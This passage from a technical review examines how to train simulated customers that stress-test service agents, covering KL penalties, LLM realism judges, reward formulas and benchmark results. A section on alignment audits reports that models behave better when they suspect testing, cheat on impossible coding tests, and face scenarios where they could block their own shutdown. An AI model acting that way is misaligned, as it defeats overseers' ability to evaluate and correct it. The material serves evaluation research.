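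The imitation model predicted human moves well but played badly, while search without a penalty played well but predicted human moves badly. With $\lambda=0.1$, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda=0.001$, it beat unpenalized search by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human moves. In chess, a model that imitated players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3% with a moderate penalty but lowered it to 52.4% with the weakest penalty tested.

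*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method from search to reinforcement learning. The training produced both a model of human play and an agent that responds well to that model, much as a developer might train a simulator and an agent together. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of the paper's agents ranked first and third.

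Some optimization made these programs more human, probably because people plan ahead to win, and searching for winning moves added planning that the imitation models had not fully captured. There is no similar reason to expect a simulated customer to become more human by searching for ways to make the agent fail, so at best the penalty limits how much realism the simulator loses.

Simulated drivers are closer in purpose to simulated users, since developers use them to test self-driving systems. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded simulated drivers for reaching a destination and penalized them for diverging from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. A small penalty cut their average distance from the paths people had driven from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share reaching their destinations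 fell by about 1%. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving in new scenes, the collision rate fell from 27.3% to 14.7%.

The human model reached its goal only about half the time, compared with 93% for the penalized drivers in the same training scenes. A flawed base model can therefore still be useful if the reward corrects its flaws. The reward for a hardened simulator would instead reinforce some flaws, such as forgetting to mention an item, because they make the agent fail.

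Cornelisse and Vinitsky also tracked the drivers' divergence from the human model during training. Rewards rose in much the same way with and without the penalty, but without it the divergence kept growing, so a developer who watches only the reward won't see the simulator drift.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) tests how much human data such a base model needs. A driver trained with no human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with replayed human traffic. Adding a penalty for departing from a model trained on 10 minutes of human driving lowered this to 1.4%, and using 30 minutes lowered it to 0.7%. More data hardly helped, with rates of 0.6% at three hours and 0.8% at thirty hours. A separate realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to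 the quality of the human model. The best system trained mainly by imitation scored 0.755 for realism but caused more collisions.

Thirty minutes is unlikely to be enough to simulate customers. In the 2024 study, a driver chose among 651 combinations of steering and acceleration at each step, and most steps in ordinary traffic resemble one another. A customer can write almost anything, and difficult situations are rare. The plateau in realism is the more useful result here because it suggests that a better base model matters more than tuning the penalty further.

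The driving studies also measure the divergence in the reverse direction, $\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)$, which penalizes a simulator for dropping behavior that the base shows. For the agent that fails 20% of base users, raising failures to 99% gives a divergence of 1.54 nats in the usual direction and 3.19 in reverse, and the reverse divergence grows without limit as failures approach 100%. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form made little difference in their games, but it would matter more for a hardened simulator, since the reverse form always keeps some customers whom the agent serves correctly.

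### Searching for likely failures

The closest precedent for optimizing difficulty comes from aircraft safety. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for ways to make an aircraft collision-avoidance system fail. They point out that a tester can almost always force a failure, for example by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment, so the useful question is which failures are likely.

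The tester controls the random parts of the environment, such as another aircraft's movements. It gets a fixed reward if a failure occurs, and otherwise a penalty based on how far the aircraft were from a failure. Its reward at each step also includes the log-probability of the disturbance it chose, so it learns to prefer failures that need only ordinary events.

This is nearly the KL objective. Expanding the penalty gives

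$$-\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p_0(x)]+H(p),$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the simulator's conversations are. Lee and colleagues use the first term without the second, so their optimum is the single most likely failure. An engineer can learn a lot from the most likely collision, but an agent in training needs many kinds of customers. Also, every extra word lowers a conversation's probability, so the single most likely failing conversation might be a customer who types "no" and leaves.

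*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found likelier failures more efficiently. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a reward for likely actions can lead a tester to take only likely actions and never find a failure. They used the Go-Explore algorithm to find failures that other reinforcement learning methods missed. A hardened simulator faces the same risk when the agent is very good, because most groups of rollouts then contain no failure and the simulator can learn only from the penalty.

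Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which one system fails and an older system doesn't. A developer could adapt this by giving two agents the same simulated customer and rewarding the customer only when the first agent fails and the second doesn't. This rule would remove many tasks that the customer had made impossible, although the two conversations would soon diverge.

### Choosing the base model

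A prompted assistant is the easiest base user model to obtain and probably the worst. When Gul and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to play a user without fine-tuning it, 2.6% of its conversations passed as human with at least one detector, compared with 68.2% after they fine-tuned it on real users' messages.

When the base user model is a prompted assistant, the penalty can make the simulator less realistic. Real users in that study conveyed 56% of their sub-goals in the first message, while two prompted assistants conveyed between 70% and 77%. A simulator anchored to one of those assistants would be penalized for leaving as much out of its first message as real users do.

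A fine-tuned base sounds more human but makes more mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, Gul and colleagues' model left out almost a quarter of its sub-goals, and about a quarter of its conversations failed the quality check. Many such errors would make an agent fail, and at the optimum in the formula they cause the same share of failures as in the base model. Suppose the agent fails 20% of base conversations and the simulated user is at fault in 40% of those, the share that Seshadri and colleagues found. Hardening then raises the share of all conversations in which the user is at fault from 8% to 40% at the limit, where the agent fails every conversation, and the penalty does not prevent this.

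The remedy is to redefine $d(x)$ to equal 1 only when the agent fails *and* the conversation is valid. In this example, 12% of base conversations then count as failures, and conditioning on them moves the simulator 2.1 nats from the base model, half a nat farther than before. If the validity check is right, every failure the simulator produces is then the agent's fault.

A developer could also train the base model for realism and coverage before using it as the anchor. UserLM-2.0 has fewer omissions to amplify than the fine-tuned model it started from, but a penalty toward it would also preserve the habits that let a specialized detector identify it. Both models also learned from chatbot users rather than a shop's customers.

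Penalizing distance from the base can still allow unrealistic behavior, even when the base was trained on the right people. Fine-tuning makes $\text{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,p_0)$ small, and the penalty keeps $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$ small, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{people})$ can still be infinite. Suppose real customers never recite a task description, but the base does so in 1% of conversations. This flaw adds only 0.01 nats to $\text{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,p_0)$, so removing it would barely lower the fine-tuning loss. A simulator that always recites the description is then 4.6 nats from the base but infinitely far from people.

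Cohen and colleagues argue that this gets worse in unfamiliar situations. An ideal imitator with no data on what people do after some event has to give every simple rule of behavior some probability. They prove a bound on the KL divergence a policy then needs to earn close to the maximum reward. The bound depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unseen, and the complexity of the simplest unseen event grows extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral as the base, and found that it exploited the probability Mixtral still gives to simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the full theoretical failure.

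If the base model learned only from chatbot logs, even an agent asking for an order number could be an unfamiliar situation for the simulator. "Refuse every request" is a very simple rule. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. A simulator built this way would stop the conversation or ask a person what the customer would do. Running their version exactly takes too much computation, so they could not test it.

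### How a small divergence can hide a large change

The KL penalty is very effective against gibberish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of words that would score highly on a reward model, a program trained to rate a chatbot's replies. The best string they report was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

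A short decision in plain English incurs a much smaller penalty. Suppose the base refuses to give a ZIP code in 2% of conversations, and the agent can't continue without one. A simulator that always refuses is $\log 50$, or 3.9 nats, from the base. A drift in wording of 0.1 nats per word adds 20 nats over 200 words, so the penalty for a modest change of style is about five times as large as the penalty for making every customer refuse to give a ZIP code.

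The best simulator wouldn't refuse constantly, because the formula keeps refusals at their original share of failures. But training doesn't always find the best simulator. At $\beta=0.25$, the penalty for constant refusal is 0.98, which cancels almost the whole reward for a failure. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.20, which leaves a score of 0.80 when the maximum is 0.92. A simulator that starts refusing early in training could easily settle there.

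Continuing to refuse adds little to the penalty, since the base model predicts each message from the conversation so far. If the base model refuses 2% of the time at first, 50% of the time after one refusal and 80% after two, then the penalty is 4.8 nats for three refusals, compared with 3.9 for one. A real customer might give in after the second request, but a language model that has just written two refusals may well predict a third.

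Kwa and colleagues also show that the penalty can fail completely when extreme rewards aren't rare enough under the base model, because some policy then earns an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence close to zero. If the simulator uses a message with base probability $q$ in a share $\alpha$ of conversations, the divergence is about $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$. For a message with a base probability of $e^{-20}$ used in 1% of conversations, that is about 0.15 nats.

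With a pass/fail reward, this is harmless, since changing 1% of conversations can raise the failure rate by at most one percentage point. But a developer might reward the simulator for the number of tool calls the agent wastes. If the strange message sends the agent into a loop of 500 calls, using it 1% of the time adds five calls to the average, while the divergence from the base model is still only 0.15 nats. Capping the difficulty reward prevents this.

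Some methods, such as DIAL, reset the reference model after each round of training. By the formula, each round then multiplies a hardened simulator's weight on failures by $e^{1/\beta}$ again, so four rounds at $\beta=1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.25$, with 93% failures. The divergence measured in each round is at most 0.12 nats, and the four measurements add up to 0.36, but the simulator ends up 1.27 nats from the original base. Developers who train in rounds should also measure the distance from that base.

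**Averages over tokens.** Training software usually computes the divergence one token at a time. Summing these values over each conversation and averaging over the simulator's own rollouts gives the exact divergence for whole conversations. A per-token average, however, can make a large change look small. In the last row of the first table, the change from an agent that fails 20% of the time to one that always fails is only 0.008 nats per token over 200 user tokens. The constant refuser's divergence is 0.02. Both would be easy to overlook on a training chart. If the penalty itself is a per-token average, the simulator can also dilute it by adding predictable filler.

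According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and others found that penalizing changes in individual actions can be ineffective, and proposed comparing the situations a policy reaches with those the base policy reaches. For a simulated customer, that would mean comparing how often its conversations and the base model's reach, say, a third refusal or a request for a supervisor.

### The weights that simulators use

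Researchers who train user simulators with reinforcement learning have given this penalty little attention. Gul and colleagues set $\beta=0.001$ for UserLM-2.0, so moving 1.61 nats from the base lowers the reward by 0.0016, while passing the discriminator adds 1. The simulator would have to move 1,000 nats, or 5 nats for each of 200 tokens, to cancel one point of reward. This comparison is rough because their training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of conversations, but the penalty is clearly very weak.

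The UserLM-2.0 results suggest that the KL penalty did little to keep the simulator close to the base model. When the discriminator was fixed, the share of conversations passing as human fell from 68.2% to 11.3%, and the paper lists no different KL weight for that run. The full version stayed more natural because the team kept retraining the discriminator. Training for only 156 steps at a low learning rate probably also helped.

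*MIMESIS*, which rewards a simulator for showing 13 difficult but realistic behaviors, lists no KL penalty in its training configuration. It starts from a model trained on human conversations and relies on its rewards to keep the behavior natural. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train for realism alone. They limit reward hacking by capping the realism score and penalizing replies that are much longer or shorter than the real user's. They don't report a comparison of KL weights.

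No published study appears to vary only the KL weight when training a user simulator, and none of these three studies rewards the simulator for making an agent fail. The results from games and driving make a KL penalty a reasonable choice for a hardened simulator, but they don't show which weight to use.

The formula does allow a useful check on whatever weight the developer picks. Any divergence from the base splits into two parts:

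$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\underbrace{f\log\frac{f}{f_0}+(1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{1-f_0}}_{\text{needed to change the failure rate}}+\underbrace{f\,K_{\text{fail}}+(1-f)\,K_{\text{success}}}_{\text{everything else}}.$$

Here $f_0$ and $f$ are the agent's failure rates with the base and hardened simulators, and $K_{\text{fail}}$ and $K_{\text{success}}$ are the divergences between the two simulators' failing and successful conversations. Raising the failure rate from 20% to 65% requires at least 0.47 nats. If the developer measures 12 nats, the excess of about 11.5 comes from changes in what the conversations are like. Some excess is unavoidable when the agent is inconsistent, because the simulator has to favor riskier messages to raise the failure rate. But if the excess keeps growing after the failure rate has levelled off, that is a good reason to stop training and read the conversations.

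## Using a language model to judge human-likeness

Reviewing conversations by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. A judge can recognize a customer who stubbornly refuses to give a ZIP code, even though this behavior adds little to a KL penalty. It also needs no training data, and developers can change what it looks for by editing its prompt. Whether its scores make a good reward is less clear. Turing-RL and UserLM-2.0 both trained simulators for realism, not difficulty, and reached opposite conclusions on this question.

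### What to ask the judge

The simplest design has a language model give a score on a scale. Gul and colleagues tried this in place of UserLM-2.0's discriminator. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the task intent and the user's messages, and it rated how natural the messages were from 1 to 5. Its prompt included three scored examples: a real conversation (5), one by a fine-tuned simulator (3) and one by a prompted assistant (1). The team tried ten sets of examples, and with the best set the ratings were off by 1.2 points on average. A judge that always answered 3 would be off by 2 points on real conversations, so the ratings were informative but coarse.

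A judge that rates realism on a scale can also mistake real interactions for artificial ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied automated safety tests of coding agents. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently labelled real use as a test. They got smoother results by showing the judge a test transcript beside a real one and asking which was the test. They repeated this with 25 or 30 real transcripts to calculate a *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the real one.

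*Measuring eval awareness* (2026) found that judges comparing two transcripts rate either one as more realistic when it comes second. Win rates from these comparisons also implied more realism than the same judges' scores for individual transcripts, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 for Sonnet 4.5. To counter the order bias, a developer can show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments, but some simulated users then gain reward just for coming second.

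For a hardened simulator, a bias against unusual conversations matters more. When Kissane and colleagues had models compare pairs of real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated WildChat conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, while Gemini 3 Pro was less biased. A judge with this bias could also penalize an accurate simulation of a furious customer, so the real conversations used for comparison should include furious customers.

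One other design gives the judge a checklist of yes/no conditions, and another shows it earlier messages from the person the simulator is imitating.

| Design | What the judge needs | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | The conversation and perhaps some scored examples | One call; coarse, and may fail real people |
| Choice between real and simulated | A comparable real conversation | One call per pair, often many pairs; sensitive to order |
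| Checklist | Written conditions and the task intent | One or two prompts; misses faults not on the list |
| Comparison using the person's history | Several conversations by one person, and that person's real reply | Long prompts; many logs have few returning users |

### Turing-RL: comparing a reply with the person's own

In Turing-RL, Wang and colleagues give both the simulator and the judge a person's history. The simulator, Qwen3-8B, reads several of the person's earlier conversations, a short persona that another model wrote from them, and the current conversation up to the point where the person replied. It then writes some reasoning and a reply. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, reads the same history and conversation, followed by the real and simulated replies in random order.

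The judge gives each reply up to one point for responding to the right thing, one for having a goal this person might have, and one for matching the person's style and length. It subtracts points for copying, speaking in the wrong role, attacking a claim nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. The difference between the totals becomes a rating $s$ from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 means that the real reply is clearly the human one, 7 means that the simulated reply is, and 4 means that the judge can't tell. The reward is

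$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

In one training example, a person asked a chatbot where rain comes from, then wrote "is it safe to drink the rain". The simulator's version was "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real reply 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 (2.8 in total) and the simulated one 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 (2.0 in total). That difference produces a rating of 3 and a reward of 0.33.

The judge identified the real reply, but its explanation, that this person consistently types in lowercase and often omits question marks, was wrong. Of the seven earlier messages it was given, five begin with a capital letter and six end with a question mark. The low style score therefore pushed the simulator away from habits this person mostly has and toward a general idea of how people type.

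Ratings are capped at 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones. But a rating of 5 earns 0.67, while a reply that the judge can't tell from the real one earns 0.5, so the simulator still has some incentive to seem more human than the person.

The team tested the method on chatbot conversations from PRISM, holding out 128 people and 880 of their replies, and on Reddit discussions, holding out two whole forums with 102 people and 267 replies. They compared it with two other rewards, starting from the same fine-tuned model. One used a judge to score how well a reply covered the main points of the real reply. The other was the log-probability of the person's actual words, given the simulator's reasoning. Both treat the real reply as the correct answer, though the person could have said many other things.

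Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the results on the same seven-point scale. Turing-RL scored highest in both domains, at about 4.3 on chat and between 3.5 and 3.8 on Reddit, depending on how the simulator's input described the person. The similarity reward did not significantly improve human-likeness over fine-tuning alone. Turing-RL also matched the similarity reward on similarity, but that required scores of only about 5% on chat and 3% on Reddit.

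In the human test, 360 paid participants read a person's history and chose which of two replies that person had written. Each figure below comes from 600 choices and has a margin of error of about five or six points. The test did not include the log-probability version.

| Training | Simulated reply chosen, chat | Simulated reply chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
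| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

A simulator that nobody can tell from a person would score 50%, so a higher percentage is not always better. On chat, the fine-tuned model was already at that level, and Turing-RL scored 57%, significantly higher than both alternatives. Participants therefore mistook the simulator for the person more often than they recognized the person, as expected from the incentive left by the cap. On Reddit, there was a shortfall, which the Turing reward and the similarity reward made up equally well.

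Human participants may also be weak judges. On 50 people from each domain, Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as often as the participants did in most conditions. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet because cases it rated 4 are excluded, while participants had to choose every time. The human test cost about $2,880.

Wang and colleagues also tried the chat-trained simulators on MS-TOD, a set of task-oriented dialogues closer to customer service. Sonnet's average human-likeness rating rose from 3.27 after fine-tuning to 3.65 with the similarity reward and 3.86 with the Turing reward. But in the example they print, an agent has found the user a ride, and Turing-RL's user asks for the pickup address, which the passenger would normally give the agent. The question sounds human enough, so a human-likeness rating won't reliably catch this kind of mistake.

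### Why UserLM-2.0 led to the opposite conclusion

Gul and colleagues found that training on an LLM judge's scores made conversations less natural than training with no naturalness reward at all. This happened both with the five-point scale and with a judge that chose between a real and a simulated conversation. They recommend limiting the use of LLM judges for naturalness.

Lack of access to real text can't be the whole explanation. The judge that chose between conversations saw the real one, written for the same task intent, and before training it picked correctly 71% of the time. But neither of UserLM-2.0's judges saw the person's history. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness belongs to a whole body of conversations and is hard to infer from a few examples. A history narrows the judge's task to recognizing one person. Wang and colleagues tested only the effect of removing the history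 from the simulator, so the value of giving it to the judge is unknown.

The two simulators also had different tasks. Turing-RL writes one reply in a conversation that is otherwise real. UserLM-2.0 writes up to six messages, each following its own earlier ones, so it can also pace the conversation badly or never end it. Wang and colleagues could also penalize chat replies shorter than 0.6 or longer than 1.4 times the real reply, which stops the simulator from using length as an easy shortcut. That penalty requires a real reply for comparison, and the third message in a wholly simulated conversation has none.

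The final scoring also differed. Trained detectors, which can learn statistical patterns that a reader overlooks, scored UserLM-2.0. Another LLM judge with similar criteria scored Turing-RL, as did people who could not tell even the fine-tuned model's chat replies from real ones. A detector trained on Turing-RL's output might well identify it easily.

Finally, Gul and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, and Wang and colleagues used one more than forty times larger. The UserLM-2.0 result is therefore good evidence against small judges that score whole conversations, but weaker evidence against judges in general. No published comparison varies these factors one at a time. But a hardened simulator has to produce whole conversations, so the UserLM-2.0 result is the more relevant warning.

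### StressSim's checklist

StressSim optimizes for difficulty and uses its judges only to check whether a conversation is valid. Sharma and colleagues require a valid conversation to meet five conditions on the user's behavior and one on information. Two people applied the same rubric to 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had marked invalid. The last three columns give *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement.

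| Condition | What the simulated user must do | Judge and annotator 1 | Judge and annotator 2 | Both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Sound like a plausible customer, not a software tester | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Self-consistent | Not contradict earlier statements | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Progressive | Not block progress after reasonable clarification | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Non-repetitive | Not keep repeating a request or complaint | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
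| Goal-seeking | Genuinely try to complete the task | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Information coverage | Convey everything the agent needs | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| All conditions | | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of cases, and would agree on a share $p_e$ if they used their labels equally often but at random, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

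It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

After correcting for chance, the 90% agreement between the judge and annotator 1 gives a kappa of only 0.34. The published precision and recall imply that the judge rejected 13 of the 100 conversations for missing information, while annotator 1 rejected only 3, all among those 13, so they agreed on 90. Raters who reject 13% and 3% at random would agree $0.13\times0.03+0.87\times0.97=84.8\%$ of the time, so kappa is $(0.90-0.848)/(1-0.848)$, or 0.34. Annotator 2 rejected 8 conversations, all among the judge's 13, which gives a kappa of 0.74.

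The judge's prompt may have caused some of this disagreement. One rule requires the user to mention a piece of information before the agent does, but another accepts information the agent introduced if the user confirms it. The annotators also agreed with each other least on this condition, so the rule probably needs rewriting.

A strict judge errs in the safer direction, since its mistakes discard usable conversations instead of penalizing the agent for not knowing facts it never received. The judge also caught every case that either annotator found, but there were few. A judge that misses a quarter of such cases would still catch all eight that annotator 2 found about one time in ten.

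The more important errors are invalid conversations that the judge passes, because each one can count as an agent failure. Of the 51 conversations the judge passed overall, annotator 1 would have rejected 5 and annotator 2 would have rejected 3. Optimizing simulated users against the judge could raise that share.

High agreement on the five behavioral conditions shows that the model applies the rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric describes how real customers behave. The annotators did not compare the simulated users with real ones, and the study does not report how many real conversations would pass the rubric.

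### A customer who knows the restaurant's database number

Sharma and colleagues print a conversation that is a hard case for the "natural" condition. The simulator's instructions for this conversation told it to avoid system-like language. The simulated user wants a restaurant table on Sunday and a train on Monday. When the agent, GPT-5.4-nano, mentions that the Lucky Star restaurant has the internal number 19197, the user asks it to confirm a booking at "Lucky Star (19197)". Later the agent gives the train's schedule number, and the user asks about the train "with schedule id 6".

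The agent had shown both numbers first, so the simulator didn't leak anything from the task's hidden data. Real customers do copy numbers from the screen, but someone who has already named a restaurant has little reason to add its database number. In another printed conversation, the user identifies a credit card by its last four digits and then adds its internal code, "credit_card_1061405", which the agent had also displayed. The same user picks a replacement chair by item number, which is ordinary because the agent had asked for one.

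The numbers also had nothing to do with the agent's main mistake. After booking the restaurant, the user asked, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?", without mentioning a train. The agent thought this was about the restaurant and moved the booking from Sunday to Monday. The question was ambiguous, but a good agent would have asked what it meant before changing a confirmed booking.

A check that rejects every conversation containing an internal number would discard this useful failure, but ignoring such numbers would let the agent practice with customers who supply exact database keys, which makes finding the right record too easy.

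A naturalness check should therefore account for where the number came from, which a script can mostly determine without a judge. If the number appears in neither the task intent nor the agent's earlier messages, the simulator made it up or had access to information it shouldn't have, and the conversation is invalid. If the agent asked for the number, the user behaved normally. If the agent only displayed it, the developer can remove it from the user's message, replay the conversation several times, and keep the failure if the agent still makes the same mistake. Agents that don't show customers internal numbers would avoid most of these cases.

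### Realism checks in alignment audits

Many models recognize when they are being tested and may then behave better than they would with real users, so safety researchers have measured whether more realistic simulated users change the tested model's behavior. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, simulates the user and the tools while trying to get another model to misbehave. Petri doesn't train the auditor for realism or difficulty.

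Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a prompted classifier that checks each of the auditor's turns and requests a rewrite of any that look implausible. The tested model never sees the rejected version. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version of the tool, leaves this filter off by default. If a developer turns it on, each turn needs a realism score of at least 0.6, a default the developer can change. Like the minimum of plausibility discussed earlier, the filter doesn't reward the auditor for scoring above the threshold.

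Anthropic tested the classifier on ten models, together with hand-edited scenarios that gave the auditor more background and left it less to invent. For Claude models, the table gives the median relative drop in how often they showed suspicion of being tested.

| Change to the audit | Drop in stated suspicion |
|---|---|
| Edited scenarios | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

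These figures include only suspicion that the model put into words. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

Several models took fewer unrequested actions in the more realistic audits. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that the models often missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material. This matters for hardened simulators because a realism check can make a test easier by hiding the difficulty the test was meant to contain. Anthropic tries to remove only avoidable signs of a test, such as implausible user behavior or inconsistent tool results, while keeping the unusual circumstances the scenario needs. For a simulated customer, that would mean rewriting a complaint that sounds like a test script while keeping the customer's decision to change an order halfway through.

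Kissane and colleagues improved realism in another way, by giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In 50 audits where a coding agent could cheat on an impossible test, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and *Measuring eval awareness* found a bias in its win rates, so the increase is more meaningful than the final level. Sonnet 4.5 was also the tested model, and its cheating rate did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic.

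Real material did not help everywhere. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario. The rewrite raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material then raised it only to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues also report negative results for chat-based audits, which are closer to user simulation than coding is.

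## Setting the balance between realism and difficulty

Developers must also decide how much realism to sacrifice to make the agent fail, whichever measure of realism they use. That depends partly on the formula that combines the realism and difficulty scores, and partly on how difficult the simulated customers should be.

### Five ways to combine two scores

Suppose a search has found three tactics for a simulated customer. For simplicity, every conversation using a given tactic has the same realism score, from 0 to 1.

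| Tactic | Agent fails | Realism | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Product | Gate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives vague answers | 40% | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Reveals details late | 55% | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.385 | 0.55 |
| Talks like a test script | 95% | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.285 | 0 |

With a weighted sum, the test script scores highest until λ reaches about 0.92, and the vague customer scores highest above that. The customer who reveals details late does not score highest at any λ, although that customer may be the most useful of the three. A developer who raises λ a little at a time would see the simulator jump from one extreme to the other.

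*MIMESIS* uses a weighted sum to train its simulator to show difficult behavior. The reward is

$$r=\frac{2.0\,e+1.5\,p+1.0\,n+0.5\,c}{5},$$

where $e$ measures how fully the customer shows the assigned behavior, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ naturalness and $c$ consistency with the task. A customer who does everything else perfectly but contradicts the task throughout scores 0.90. One who keeps to the task but shows the behavior only 70% as fully scores 0.88. In training, the simulator hardly used this loophole, since consistency rose by 0.03 for the larger model and fell by 0.01 for the smaller one. But nothing in the formula prevented it.

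Multiplying realism by the failure rate gives no reward to a customer with zero realism, but above zero, a higher failure rate can make up for lower realism. For example, halving realism from 0.9 to 0.45 leaves the reward at 0.36 if the failure rate doubles from 40% to 80%. Multiplication also offers little protection against unrealistic customers if the judge rarely gives low realism scores. If the judge gave the test script 0.4 instead of 0.3, its reward would be 0.38, higher than the vague customer's.

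A pass/fail gate rewards a failure only if the conversation reaches a minimum realism score. The simulator therefore loses no reward by lowering realism to that minimum, but gets none if it goes lower. In practice gates make mistakes, so the simulator can benefit from tactics that only sometimes pass. A tactic that always makes the agent fail but passes the gate only 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.60, more than the 0.55 in the table. Subtracting one point for each rejected conversation reduces that average to 0.20.

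A constraint with a tolerance applies to a whole batch of conversations, and it matters whether the tolerance is a percentage of all conversations or only of the failed ones. Suppose an agent fails 20% of valid conversations, and the developer lets 5% of all conversations be invalid. If the simulator makes the task impossible in that 5%, the overall failure rate rises to 24%, and the simulator causes more than a fifth of the failures. Setting the tolerance at 5% of failures would limit that share to 5%.

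Finally, the developer can postpone the choice by keeping every candidate that is *non-dominated*, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one. All three tactics in the table are non-dominated. A fourth with a 50% failure rate and a realism of 0.6 would not be, because revealing details late is better on both scores. This method keeps the middle option that the weighted sum missed, but it also keeps the test script, so the developer still needs to set a minimum for realism.

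### StressSim: 20 conversations per task

StressSim appears to use a weighted sum. If a task has $m$ sub-tasks, $S_j$ is 1 when the agent completes sub-task $j$, and $C$ is 1 when the conversation is valid, Sharma and colleagues give the simulator the score

$$R=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_j-\beta(1-C),$$

with β = 5. If the agent completes one of two sub-tasks in a valid conversation, the score is −0.5.

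The simulated customer has a planner, which decides what to do next, and a writer, which sees only the plan and turns it into a message. The search changes only the planner's instructions. A language model first writes several versions of them, and the search tests each one in a single conversation. For each of the highest-scoring valid versions, the model reads the score, excerpts from the conversation and a list of what went wrong, then writes new versions based on them. The search tests these the same way and keeps the best of the old and new versions. After four rounds and 20 conversations in total, the simulated customer for that task uses the highest-scoring version.

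Sharma and colleagues then collected five valid conversations for each of 50 tasks per domain, discarding invalid ones and trying again up to 15 times.

| Domain and agent | Ordinary customer | Hardest hand-written customer | StressSim | StressSim valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 96% |
| MultiWOZ, Kimi K2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 | 94% |
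| MultiWOZ, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 | 100% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 90% |
| Retail, Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 92% |
| Retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 100% |
| Airline, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 94% |
| Airline, Kimi K2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 | 94% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 | 92% |

The middle columns of the table show pass^4, which requires success on all four attempts and so makes the effect look larger than the one-attempt success rate does. On the retail tasks, Kimi's pass^4 fell from 0.320 to zero, while its one-attempt rate fell from 55.2% to 27.2%. GPT-5.4-nano was already so weak on the airline tasks that its one-attempt rate did not fall (it went from 9.6% to 10.4%).

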